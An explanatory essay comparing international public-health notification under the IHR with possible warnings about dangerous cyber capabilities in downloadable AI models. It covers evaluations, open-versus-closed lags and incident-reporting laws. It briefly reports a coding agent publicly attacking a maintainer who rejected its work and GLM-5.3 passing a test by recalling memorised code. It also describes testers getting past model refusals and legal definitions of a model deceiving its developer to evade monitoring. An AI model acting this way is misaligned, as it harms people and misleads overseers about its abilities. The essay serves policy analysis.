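# Public-health alerting and international notification as models for warnings about AI capabilities

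## Why would governments need a warning about a model that anyone can download?

Public-health alerting means telling governments, hospitals and laboratories about a health threat early enough for them to act. The main international rules, the International Health Regulations (IHR), legally require countries to report certain events to the World Health Organization (WHO), the United Nations agency for health. Other systems search news and rumours for signs of outbreaks, and national networks carry alerts to doctors. All of these systems deal with the risk that an infection that starts in one country can reach others before anyone there has heard of it.

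Some AI models now pose a similar problem. Their developers publish them as files that cross borders within hours, and a dangerous ability may be discovered only after many people have downloaded them. There is no equivalent of the International Health Regulations (IHR) for such a discovery.

### What a developer gives up by publishing the weights

An AI model consists largely of its weights, the numbers set during training that determine how it turns an input into an output. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on its own computers and lets customers use the model through a website or a programming interface. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights, so anyone can download, run and modify the model. Leading examples in 2026 come from the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot AI (which makes Kimi) and Zhipu AI (also called Z.ai, which makes the GLM series).

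There are good reasons to want such models. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI, notes that users can run an open model without sending data to its provider, adapt it to their own tasks, and rely on a version that the provider cannot change or retire.

That last benefit also makes misuse harder to stop. Because every request to a closed model passes through the developer's computers, a developer who learns of misuse can watch for more of it, screen requests with automatic filters, ban accounts, change the model or withdraw it. A downloaded copy sends nothing back to the developer and stays as it is unless its holder replaces it. Deleting the original from a hosting site doesn't remove existing copies. One safeguard, training the model to refuse harmful requests,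 remains in the downloaded copy, but AISI notes that anyone with the weights can often reverse it easily.

A developer's last good chance to act is therefore before it releases the model. The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* describes one attempt, from autumn 2026. Moonshot removed hacking-related data from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training and reported that the model scored 81.0% on its internal cyber benchmark, against 90.5% for a similar version trained without this filtering. Nobody outside the company had verified the numbers, and the filtered model still outperformed its predecessor.

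Once a model has been released for anyone to download, its possible targets have to protect themselves. If a closed model turns out to be good at breaking into hospital networks, the company that runs it can fix the problem for everybody, so only that company needs to know. If the model is open, every hospital with a weak network, in every country, needs to know, and the developer has no list of these hospitals and no authority over them. Governments have at least partial lists and some authority, which is the basic case for warning them.

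### Why tests before release can miss a capability

A test result depends on both the model and what the testers did to get the best out of it, such as prompting, adding tools or training it further. Specialists call this elicitation, and doing it better can raise a score a lot without changing the model's weights. Lyptus Research, for example, measures hacking ability by how long the tasks a model can handle would take a human. The Decoder reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex went from 3.1 hours to 10.5 hours on this measure when the researchers let it use ten million tokens (the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes) instead of two million. That model is closed, but the same effect applies to models that anyone can download.

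Fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on chosen material, changes the weights themselves. A careful developer can try this before release. In August 2025 OpenAI trained gpt-oss, its open model, to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking. OpenAI's *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* found that even this version fell short of o3, a closed OpenAI model. Such a test is about the best evidence a developer can offer before release, but it covers only the methods the developer thought of and the budget it used. People who download the model have years to think of other methods.

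New tools can also extend what a model can do after its weights are released. Programmers surround the model with software that lets it run commands, keep notes and try again after a failure. This software keeps improving, as do outsiders' ideas about what to try. *Open-weight models*, a page collecting the research organisation Epoch AI's work on the subject, lists a report from late October 2026 about Zhipu's GLM-5.3, which was already public by then. The model took security fixes for the Firefox browser that had been published but had not yet reached users, and turned them into working attacks for six releases at roughly $1,000 each.

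Finally, a model may do badly on a test because it refuses the tasks, and its underlying ability shows once somebody removes or bypasses the refusals. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts. They work for Anthropic, which sells closed models in competition with Zhipu, so their comparison with Anthropic's own safeguards deserves some caution. AISI, which sells no models, had a similar experience with earlier open models. When DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, the testers just asked again.

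A warning can also overstate the danger. The security firm Irregular put the released version of GLM-5.3 through 13 attack scenarios, and the model completed three of them at least once, the firm's strongest result for any open model. In a separate exercise, the model had to find flaws that testers had planted in open-source code. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that code the model remembered from training contributed to roughly 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined. A warning based on scores from that exercise would therefore partly reflect the model's memory.

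### How far open models trail closed ones

The measured lag between closed and open models is months rather than years, so defenders have little time to prepare for capabilities that closed models have already shown.

In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the best open models had lagged the best models of any kind by four months on average since January. It measured the lag with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, Epoch took the best open model available and looked for the most recent date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better. This test favors open models, because it counts one as having caught up if it scores higher in at least 5% of resampled estimates. If the open model's central score has to be higher, the lag rises to six months.

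Epoch gives two reasons the true gap may be even wider. Open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, plausibly because their developers tune them more heavily for the public ones. The index also leaves out models without enough public results, so it can miss the strongest systems of the leading closed companies, which do not always release them.

AISI looked only at hacking and estimated a gap of 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, performed about as well on 70 short tasks as the strongest closed models from four months earlier. On longer simulated attacks against whole networks, it got as far as a model released just under seven months before it. AISI treats the second comparison as weaker evidence because it had fewer simulations, and they included no active defenders. AISI also made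 no special effort to draw out the models' full abilities, so it probably underestimated the open models slightly. Correcting that error would narrow AISI's estimate of the gap, whereas correcting Epoch's two errors would widen Epoch's estimate.

AISI also says that the result concerns only hacking and supports no conclusions about other abilities. It cautions that the result does not predict whether open models will reproduce the large jump that two closed models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, made in April 2026.

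Two estimates suggest that open-weight models trail closed ones by roughly half a year in cyber capability. Anthropic had restricted Mythos Preview to selected defenders because of its skill at building complete attacks on software. At the end of September, Fasano and colleagues wrote that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model released about five months after Mythos Preview, had strong capabilities of the same kind. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* used a broader measure and placed GLM-5.3 level with the best closed models of six to seven months earlier. The estimates rest on different tests and differ too little to show whether the gap is closing.

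Closed models have meanwhile become more capable. In December 2026 AISI reported that two OpenAI models had taken over Zero Energy, a simulated company network that its builders had hardened without planting a route of attack. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that both models succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The testers had switched off the models' safeguards, and the network had no human defenders. If downloadable models continue to trail closed ones by about as long as they have recently, one with similar abilities could be available in 2027, though nobody can tell from an average lag which model it will be or when it will appear.

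Governments have begun to issue general warnings of this kind. In June 2026 the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States) published a call to action on AI-driven threats. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, interpreted it as reflecting the view that nobody can any longer restrict powerful AI hacking abilities to well-meaning users. Such advice can prompt an organisation to repair its defences, but a hospital could not learn from it that a particular model, available since the spring, has just gained a new capability.

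### Who warns whom in public health

The WHO administers the IHR, which bind 197 parties and place the duty to act on states. Each country must be able to detect, assess, report and respond to threats, and each has a National IHR Focal Point, an office that the WHO can reach at all times. In the United States, this is the operations centre of the Secretary of Health and Human Services, according to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). Countries report to the WHO first, and it can then inform other governments. They use four questions and a list of diseases to determine what they must report.

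Health ministries, the WHO and some private groups all run systems that scan news, rumours and other unstructured reports for signs of an outbreak, a method called event-based surveillance. Their analysts first sort the plausible signals from the noise, then pass the plausible ones to health officials who can check them.

The third system, the CDC's Health Alert Network (HAN), works within one country. It sends messages, graded by importance, to federal, state, territorial, tribal and local health workers, clinicians and public-health laboratories. According to CDC's *Health Alert Network (HAN)*, the messages reach more than one million people, directly or indirectly. In this system, the recipients are the ones who must act. A health department passes the message on, and a doctor examines the next patient with the warning in mind.

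The IHR are as broad as they are because of the outbreak of severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS). The International Sanitary Regulations of 1951 became the International Health Regulations in 1969 and applied to a short list of diseases, which by 2003 had shrunk to cholera, plague and yellow fever. SARS, a new form of pneumonia, appeared in southern China in late 2002, and in 2003 travellers carried it to more than two dozen countries. Some 8,000 people fell ill and nearly 800 died. Because SARS was new, it was not on the list, and the Regulations did not require any country to report it. The WHO's member states rewrote them in 2005 to cover any hazard. The new text still singles out a few diseases, but it defines disease as harmful illness "irrespective of origin or source", and an event can be merely "an occurrence that creates a potential for disease". A chemical leak can therefore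 qualify, as can a danger that has not yet made anyone ill.

### Hazards, incidents and the case of Model M

The same distinction between potential and actual harm is useful for AI. A hazard could plausibly cause harm, while an incident is an event in which harm happened or nearly happened. GLM-5.3's attacks on Firefox, in a test by researchers, revealed a hazard. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) mentions recent incidents, which were AI-assisted attacks on the Canadian government, the European Commission and a British government department. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), from the World Internet Conference, a China-based forum on internet policy, defines "AI incident" more narrowly, as an event that has led to consequences such as injury or loss of property, which excludes near misses.

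A capability warning is a message to governments or defenders that a model can do something dangerous, whether or not harm has occurred.

In a hypothetical case, a company in country A develops Model M and publishes its weights, which a platform in country B hosts. Ten weeks after the release, a university in country C fine-tunes the model and finds that the new version completes a simulated attack on a hospital network in 3 of 10 runs. In the developer's test before release, the model succeeded in 0 of 10 runs. The university has found a hazard, but there is no incident to report because no real hospital has suffered an attack.

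The closest real parallel is Moonshot's Kimi K3. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint study by UK AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), gave the model ten attempts at a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. It completed the attack once. The agencies concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks on its own if somebody directed it to and gave it initial access. They also noted that the simulation had no active defenders, no penalty for setting off alarms and an intentional path to the goal. They published on 23 July 2026. Moonshot had planned to release the weights by 27 July, and TechInformed confirms that the release went ahead. The two governments therefore had the finding before the public had the model, whereas in the invented case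 a university has the finding and the model has been public for ten weeks.

Ten runs by each team are too few to show whether fine-tuning gave Model M the ability or the developer tested honestly and missed it by chance. If both teams used the same test and fine-tuning made no difference, three successes distributed at random among the twenty runs would all fall in the university's ten about one time in ten. The distinction hardly matters to a hospital, because anyone who can repeat the university's work can have the more dangerous version either way.

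Country A has authority over the developer and country B over the platform, but neither can reach the copies already downloaded. The hospitals at risk may be outside A, B and C. It is also unclear whom the university should tell. The World Internet Conference examined 24 countries and found that fewer than 30% had relatively stable arrangements for reporting AI incidents and sharing near misses. The White House has a voluntary framework for reviewing the cyber risks of certain closed models, but The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that the framework does not so far cover open ones.

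## What must a country report to the World Health Organization, and how fast?

Under the International Health Regulations (IHR), a country must notify the WHO of any event in its territory that may amount to an international emergency, such as an unexplained outbreak. It must do so within 24 hours of assessing the event. In the hypothetical Model M case, the university that tested the model has no deadline and is not obliged to tell anyone.

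The WHO's member states last amended these rules in 2024. According to WHO's *Notification to States Parties of amendments to the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2024), the changes took effect on 19 September 2025 for most countries and a year later for four countries that had rejected an earlier set of amendments. Any country could reject the 2024 changes and keep the older wording.

### From the clinic to the capital

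Reporting starts with local health services, which every country must have and which must be able to detect more illness or death than expected for the place and time. These services must immediately pass on what they know, including symptoms, laboratory results and the number of cases. In many countries a regional authority then confirms the report and, if the event is urgent, sends it to the national government. An event is urgent if its impact on health is serious, or if it is unusual or unexpected and could easily spread.

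National officials must be able to assess every urgent report within 48 hours. If they conclude that the event is notifiable, they have up to 24 hours to tell the WHO. The Government of Canada's *Canada and the International Health Regulations* adds the two periods, for a total of 72 hours. *Assessment of Public Health Events through International Health Regulations, United States, 2007–2011* describes the rule as 72 hours from detection, but that makes the system sound faster than it is, because the 48 hours start when a report reaches national officials. An infection may have spread for weeks before any clinic noticed it.

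The two limits also differ in legal force. The 24-hour limit is in Article 6, which creates the duty to notify. The 48-hour limit is in Annex 1, among the abilities that every country must develop and maintain. Russia, Malaysia, India, the United States and New Zealand proposed adding a 48-hour limit to Article 6 (WHO, 2023), but the text adopted in 2024 does not include one. A government that takes a week to assess an event therefore shows that it lacks a required ability, but it can still meet the 24-hour limit, which starts only when the assessment is finished.

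### The office that sends the report

A country sends the notification through its National IHR Focal Point, which also gathers information from the rest of the government, including hospitals, ports and other ministries. *A survey of International Health Regulations National Focal Points experiences* (Packer, Halabi and colleagues, 2021) found that 79% of the offices that replied in late 2019 were in the health ministry.

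Gathering the information can be complicated even within one country. The UK government's *International Health Regulations 2005*, a protocol for the British Focal Point, covers communications among the health department, the UK Health Security Agency, the devolved administrations, the overseas territories, the Crown Dependencies and the WHO. The 2024 amendments also require each country to have a National IHR Authority, which coordinates the work across government. One body may serve as both the Focal Point and the Authority.

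A country's first notification can be incomplete, but the country must keep sending the WHO what it learns, such as laboratory results, case and death counts, and the measures it has taken. It must also report any difficulties and the help it needs. If the event falls partly within another organisation's field, as a radiation leak would, the WHO must notify that organisation immediately.

### Two lists and four questions

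Officials use Annex 2 of the IHR, known as the decision instrument, to decide whether to notify the WHO. It combines two lists of diseases with a test.

A country must report even a single case of four diseases without applying the test: smallpox, polio caused by wild poliovirus, human influenza of a new subtype, and SARS. The stated reason is that any such case is unusual or unexpected and may have a serious impact. Officials have to consider these two criteria when they assess other events, but for these four diseases governments have agreed in advance that both are met.

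A longer list contains diseases that have already spread quickly between countries: cholera, pneumonic plague, yellow fever, West Nile fever, and the haemorrhagic fevers Ebola, Lassa and Marburg. Countries can add diseases of special national or regional concern, such as dengue. Officials must apply the test to an outbreak of any of these diseases, but they report the outbreak only if it passes. The introduction to *Descriptive review and evaluation of the functioning of the International Health Regulations* (Anema, Druyts and colleagues, 2012) mistakenly combines the two lists, as if a country had to report every case of cholera.

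Governments must also apply the test to all other events of potential international concern, including those of unknown cause. The 2024 amendments single out clusters of severe acute respiratory disease with an unknown or novel cause, which is how covid-19 first appeared. A government must assess these clusters, but they are not on the automatic list, so it can conclude that they are not notifiable.

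The test consists of four questions.

| Question | Officials answer yes if |
|---|---|
| Is the impact on public health serious? | cases or deaths are numerous for the place, time or population; the event could have a high impact; or the country needs outside help |
| Is the event unusual or unexpected? | for example, the cause is unknown, the illness is worse than usual, or the country had eliminated the disease or never reported it |
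| Is there a significant risk of international spread? | there is a link to similar events abroad, or something else, such as a patient's recent travel, suggests that the disease could cross a border |
| Is there a significant risk of travel or trade restrictions? | similar events have led to restrictions before; suspect goods have crossed a border; the event is linked to an international gathering or a busy tourist area; or foreign officials or media have asked about it |

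A country must notify the WHO if the answer to at least two of the questions is yes. An event that is not serious must therefore be reported if it is, for example, both unexpected and likely to spread. The non-binding examples that accompany the questions set a low threshold. Under them, an event can count as serious before anyone has fallen ill, and an enquiry from foreign journalists is enough to answer yes to the question about restrictions. If fewer than two answers are yes, officials do not notify the WHO yet and reassess the event when they know more.

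The United States reported many kinds of events between 2007 and 2011. Of the 24 that appeared on a secure WHO website, half concerned influenza. The others included botulism, contaminated heparin (a drug that prevents blood clots) and an oil spill.

### A case of mpox in 2022

On 7 May 2022 the UK notified the WHO of a case of mpox, a viral disease related to smallpox, in a person who had travelled from Nigeria. Dolea's *Current practice in implementing the IHR provisions* describes this as the notification that signalled international spread. Annex 2 does not name mpox, so its four questions determined whether the UK had to report the case.

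The examples in Annex 2 suggest how British officials would have answered the questions. It was debatable whether the case was serious. There was only one patient and the UK could investigate without help, but a cautious official might have pointed to the potential for an epidemic. The case was clearly unusual, because mpox did not normally circulate in the UK. There was also a clear risk of international spread, because the infection had already crossed a border. Two yes answers were enough to require notification, so officials did not need to settle the questions about seriousness and travel restrictions.

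Nobody knew at that point how large the mpox outbreak would become. An expert committee advised on 23 June that it was not yet an international emergency, and the WHO's Director-General declared one on 23 July, eleven weeks after the British notification. A rule requiring proof of an emergency would have let the UK say nothing until then.

### When officials do not know what they have

Under Article 7 of the IHR, a country must give the WHO all relevant public-health information about any unexpected or unusual event that might be an international emergency, even if its origin is unclear. A ministry cannot wait until it knows whether a virus, a chemical or a deliberate attack made people ill. *Global Public Health Surveillance under New International Health Regulations* treats these events as part of the general duty to notify. The wording supports this reading, because Article 6 applies to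 them in full.

When officials know too little to answer the four questions, Article 8 says the country should keep the WHO informed through its Focal Point and discuss what to do, without claiming that the event is notifiable. The "should" was "may" until the 2024 amendments, and it is still weaker than the "shall" of Article 6. The country can also ask the WHO to help assess the evidence.

Unless the country agrees otherwise, the WHO does not make information from a consultation generally available to other governments until certain conditions are met, such as confirmed international spread. Formal notifications have the same protection, so Article 8 is attractive mainly because it gives a hesitant official an alternative to notifying or staying silent.

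A country reports an event that "may constitute" an emergency, and the Director-General later decides whether it is one, so an early report need not be certain. Edelstein, Heymann and colleagues (2012) defend this bias towards reporting in *Validity of International Health Regulations in Reporting Emerging Infectious Diseases*, arguing that missing an event of international concern would do more harm than a number of unnecessary reports.

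For the invented Model M, Article 8 is the easiest part of the procedure to borrow. The university's three successes in ten runs are worrying but hard to interpret, so a confidential consultation would suit them. The duty to notify is harder to transfer because it falls on the country where an event occurs. An outbreak has a location, but Model M's developer, its host and the university are in three different countries, and each government could argue that the event occurred in another. The IHR also require countries, as far as practicable, to report risks outside their territory within 24 hours of receiving evidence, but only when infected people, contaminated goods or carriers of disease such as insects have crossed a border. For AI, it would probably be simpler to place the duty on whichever government learns of the danger first.

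### Would two countries reach the same answer?

The four questions call for judgement, so two governments could disagree about the same outbreak. Haustein, Hollmeyer and colleagues, in *Should this event be notified to the World Health Organization*, tested this with a survey about ten fictitious events, ranging from a deadly pneumonia among health workers to arsenic in drinking water. Of the 193 Focal Points invited, 142 (74%) took part between November 2009 and January 2010.

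For each event, the Focal Points answered the four questions and decided whether the IHR required notification. Seven public-health experts assessed the same events independently. The researchers accepted the panel's answer as the standard only if at least five of the seven agreed.

Median agreement among the Focal Points was 78%, but it varied widely between events. It was 80% for the six events that most of them wanted to notify and 55% for the other four, only slightly above the 50% expected by chance.

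The Focal Points also agreed with the expert panel much more often about what to report than about what to leave out. A median of 82% concurred on the five events the panel considered notifiable, compared with 51% on the four it considered not notifiable. A typical office recognised four of the five events that needed reporting, but only two of the four that did not. The panel could not agree on the tenth event, an outbreak of foot-and-mouth disease in animals, which 78% of Focal Points would have reported.

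Much of the disagreement was about thresholds. Officials had to decide how large a rise in dengue cases had to be to count as serious, and whether a hospital infection that resists every antibiotic is still unexpected when resistance is increasing worldwide. Five of the ten judgements on which opinion was most evenly divided were about the risk of international spread.

Focal Points also did not always apply the rule. Some 64% of them gave at least one verdict that did not follow from their own answers, and this happened in 15% of all assessments. On balance, these inconsistencies made them report less. Across the events to which the rule applied, 71% of answers found at least two criteria satisfied, but only 66% concluded that the IHR required notification. By the experts' standard, following the rule strictly would have produced more unnecessary reports without catching significantly more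 of the events that needed reporting.

These results come from an anonymous exercise in which no country risked losing tourists, and participants may have wanted to look cautious. The WHO funded the study and employed two of its authors.

### Does the test pick out the right events?

Five notifiable events and four others are too few to measure accuracy well. Edelstein and colleagues therefore used 175 real events involving new, resurgent or drug-resistant infections. One investigator answered the four questions for each event using only the information available at the time. Three experts, who did not see the investigator's decisions, then judged in hindsight whether each event had been of international concern.

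The experts put 46 of the 175 events in that category, and the test would have caught 44 of them, a sensitivity of 95.6%. It would also have flagged 80 of the other 129, a specificity of only 38%. Strict use of the test would have produced 124 reports, little more than a third of them about events that mattered internationally.

The investigator's answers matched the experts' hindsight least often on seriousness (50% of events) and unusualness (58%), compared with 81% for international spread and 96% for travel or trade restrictions. A government that wanted fewer unnecessary reports should therefore start by defining "serious" and "unusual" more tightly. Clearer guidance on international spread would also help, because the 142 Focal Points in the earlier study often disagreed about it, even though the investigator predicted it fairly well.

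Real reports are probably more useful than these figures imply, because officials discard the least likely events before applying the test. The study also covered only infections, so it offers little guidance on chemical or radiation accidents. Edelstein and colleagues consider the low specificity acceptable while countries report rarely, but they warn that checking false alarms would take more resources as the number of reports grew.

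### Why reports still arrive late or not at all

In 2009 and 2010, Anema and colleagues interviewed 29 Focal Points and surveyed 133, and 95% of those surveyed found Annex 2 always or usually useful for deciding what to notify. While 84% considered it fully relevant to SARS, only 45% considered it fully relevant to chemical contamination and 27% to diseases among animals. The IHR cover every kind of hazard, but a Focal Point inside a health ministry mostly hears about infections. In the survey, 95% could obtain data on new types of influenza, but only 29% could obtain data on radiation spills.

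Getting approval also takes time. In the same survey, 89% thought the 24-hour limit reasonable, but 40% needed clearance from two or three people or offices before they could notify. A decade later, more than 35% of the 121 Focal Points surveyed by Packer and colleagues needed other ministries or agencies to clear a notification. After finding an event notifiable, 69% said they usually took 24 to 48 hours to notify, and 28% said 48 to 72 hours. Some of the first group may have just met the 24-hour limit, but the second group usually missed it.

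Fear of the consequences can also affect how quickly countries report. In Packer and colleagues' survey, 53% of respondents said that concern about how the WHO would use the information affected how quickly they reported, and 33% mentioned damage to tourism or trade. Only 5% admitted that they had ever decided not to notify the WHO of a potential emergency, though that figure depends on their honesty.

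A WHO audit found that Focal Points were not yet a major source of early information, and researchers disagree about how much Annex 2 itself is to blame. Haustein and colleagues attributed the problem to obstacles within countries, such as weak surveillance and political pressure, and WHO's *Annex 2 of the International Health Regulations (2005)* repeats that conclusion. Anema and colleagues suggested that vague criteria, though intended to bring in more reports, may give officials room to decide against reporting. The ten-scenario study offers some support for this, since officials sometimes found two criteria satisfied and still saw no duty to notify, but the difference was only five percentage points. Sharper criteria would probably help a little, but a Focal Point would still have to wait for a minister's approval.

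### What a list and a test achieve together

Officials can apply a list quickly and with little argument, but it covers only known dangers. A test can cover a new disease, but it leaves room for debate even when the danger is obvious, and a reluctant government can answer no. Annex 2 removes that option for the four diseases on which countries have already agreed, and leaves officials to judge events that nobody could have listed. The longer list, which includes cholera and Ebola, is a compromise under which officials must apply the test but remain free to decide.

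The combination also lets governments learn from an outbreak without having to predict the next one. The rules did not mention SARS in 2003, but countries must now report even a single case. The IHR require the WHO to review periodically how Annex 2 is working, but changing the text is slow. The wording on unexplained respiratory disease took effect almost six years after the first known cases of covid-19. Until such a change takes effect, only the test can cover a new danger.

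## Which AI capabilities should trigger a warning?

Laws in the European Union and California require some AI developers to report certain incidents within days, and a similar New York law takes effect on 1 January 2027. None of these laws clearly requires anyone to report a dangerous capability in published model weights before it causes harm. A voluntary European code comes closest to requiring this.

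| Rule | Who reports, and to whom | Deadline for the first report | New capability in public weights, no harm yet |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems, to national authorities | 2 to 15 days | No duty |
| EU AI Act, Article 55, and its Code of Practice | Providers of the most advanced general-purpose models, to the EU's AI Office | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the Code | No incident to report, but signatories of the Code must keep their risk report up to date |
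| California, SB 53 | Developers of the largest models, to the state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | No duty |
| New York, RAISE Act | Developers of the largest models, to an office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours; 24 hours in the same urgent cases | No duty |

### What counts as a serious incident in the EU

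The AI Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. In the invented Model M case, the university's simulated attack led to none of these.

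Article 73 applies this definition to high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. General-purpose models come under Article 55, so the European Commission (2025) leaves them out of its draft guidance on Article 73. Article 55 covers only models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training took more than 10^25 computing operations. Their providers must report serious incidents to the AI Office, which supervises these models for the Commission, but the article does not specify a number of days.

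The Code of Practice, which providers can sign to help demonstrate compliance, fills that gap. According to the non-profit Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), signatories must file a first report within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity, updates every four weeks, and a final report within 60 days of the incident's resolution. The law firm BCLP's *The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* gives the deadline for a first report as two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure and five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* includes the theft of model weights among these breaches, so a signatory may have to report a theft before the thief has harmed anyone.

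The Code also offers a possible route for reporting a new capability. Before putting a model on the market, a signatory sends the AI Office a report on the model's risks, and Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer* lists a commitment to keep this report up to date. Signatories must also watch outside sources, including research papers, for incidents. If the developer of the invented Model M had signed the Code, it would probably have to reassess the model after reading the university's results and send the AI Office a revised report. The revised report would inform one regulator, but the Code does not turn it into a warning for hospitals or for governments outside the EU.

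### California's four kinds of incident

AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), from an online archive of AI laws, reproduces the full statute. It recognises four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and death or bodily injury results.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- Loss of control of a model causes death or bodily injury.
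- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things: give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carry out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human supervision; or evade the control of its developer or user.

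Deception is the only kind that requires no harm. San Francisco Public Press' *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* likewise finds that three of the four kinds require injury or death to have already occurred, although enough property damage would also satisfy the second kind.

The invented Model M fits none of them. Nobody has suffered harm, and the model did not deceive its developer. The 24-hour rule covers an urgent hazard only if an incident has already occurred, since it applies when "a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk". The legislature's findings justify reporting as a way for the government to respond if "advanced capabilities emerge" that may threaten the public, but the statute leaves the emergence of such capabilities out of its definition of a critical safety incident.

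The duty also applies only to developers that trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold, and only those with annual revenue above $500 million face penalties. The university only fine-tuned a finished model, so it would almost certainly fall outside the law. California encourages reports about smaller models but does not require them. Its legislature acknowledged that models behind the frontier may eventually pose a catastrophic risk and need further legislation. Open models trail closed ones by about half a year in hacking, so they may become dangerous soon after the strongest closed models do.

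A researcher can still report voluntarily. Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* links to a confidential portal for developers and members of the public. But a report must explain why the event qualifies as a critical safety incident, and the university could not honestly claim that its simulation does. Officials must review reports from developers but need not review those from the public. The law lets them pass reports to the federal government and to other parts of the state government, but does not mention foreign governments.

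### How New York narrowed its trigger

New York's legislature originally passed a broader rule. DWT's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) describes a duty to report events that demonstrably increased the risk of "critical harm", meaning at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act* includes among these events unauthorised access to a model's weights and a model acting without a user's request. An official could have stretched the wording to cover a worrying test result, but the examples concerned things that happened to a model or that it did in use.

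Governor Kathy Hochul signed this version in December 2025 after agreeing with lawmakers to change it. She signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. It replaced the old trigger, which was based on increased risk, with California's four kinds of incident, most of which involve actual harm.

The amended text (New York State Assembly, 2026) sets a stricter deadline than California's law. The 72 hours start when the developer determines that an incident has occurred, or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. A developer therefore cannot delay the deadline by leaving its assessment unfinished, whereas a government can under the IHR.

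The new office could try to add a capability trigger without new legislation, because the law lets it consider additional reporting requirements that would help safety and transparency. But the law's examples are modest, such as information after an incident and plans for sharing information, and a developer might challenge a much broader duty.

### Eight criteria and ten incidents

Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, examined whether rules of this kind catch the right incidents. They drew up eight criteria for deciding when an AI incident needs an international response, borrowing from public health, finance, aviation and other fields. An assessor works through them in order:

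1. Was AI a causal factor?
2. Does an existing exclusion apply, such as one for military use?
3. Did the incident involve help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, the theft of weights, or the developer's loss of control? Any of these calls for immediate escalation, even without confirmed harm.
4. Does the incident share a root cause with earlier ones? If so, the assessor judges them together.
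5. What kind of harm occurred, and how severe was it on a five-level scale?
6. Does containing the incident require international coordination?
7. Would permanent damage in one country affect others?
8. Did a narrow escape reveal a weakness that other systems or countries share?

An incident leads to escalation, meaning that governments need to coordinate, if it meets the third criterion, or if the harm reaches one of the top two levels and can spread across borders. A near miss can lead to an alert, meaning that governments should share information or offer help. If AI played no part or an exclusion applies, the assessor discards the incident, and no international response is necessary.

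Gomez and colleagues tried the criteria on ten documented incidents and escalated five. These were a cyber-espionage campaign that used Anthropic's Claude Code, large numbers of sexualised deepfakes made with the chatbot Grok, psychological harm among chatbot users, and two Russian influence operations. Two other incidents resulted in alerts. In the first, researchers gained access to an exposed database containing about 1.5 million access tokens from Moltbook, a platform for AI agents. In the second, a coding agent publicly attacked a software maintainer who had rejected its work.

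The other three were discarded. One concerned military targeting, which existing rules often exclude. Another concerned OpenAI's alleged failure to alert the authorities about violent conversations with a user who later carried out a school shooting. The chatbot might have helped detect the danger but did not cause it.

The last was an alleged plot in India to use the poison ricin. The authorities disrupted the plot. Nobody had confirmed that the suspects used AI, and the accused already knew some toxicology. The assessment ended at the first criterion, so it never reached the third, which covers help with chemical and biological weapons.

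The assessors may have been right to discard the ricin plot, but they should not have treated unconfirmed AI involvement as if it were absent. Under Annex 2 of the IHR, by contrast, an unknown cause is a reason to call an event unusual. The first criterion already allows for different levels of confidence, so a small change would be enough. Assessors could discard a case when they have evidence that AI played no part, and keep it open while they don't know.

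The exercise shows where the criteria are hard to apply, but it is weak evidence of their accuracy, because the same team designed and applied them and no independent panel decided the right answers. Two of the five escalations, for the deepfakes and the psychological harm, also depended on a judgement that the severity scale did not support. Neither case reached the fourth level in any single category of harm, but the team escalated both after considering the combined effect of many smaller harms.

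### Why waiting for harm misses hazards

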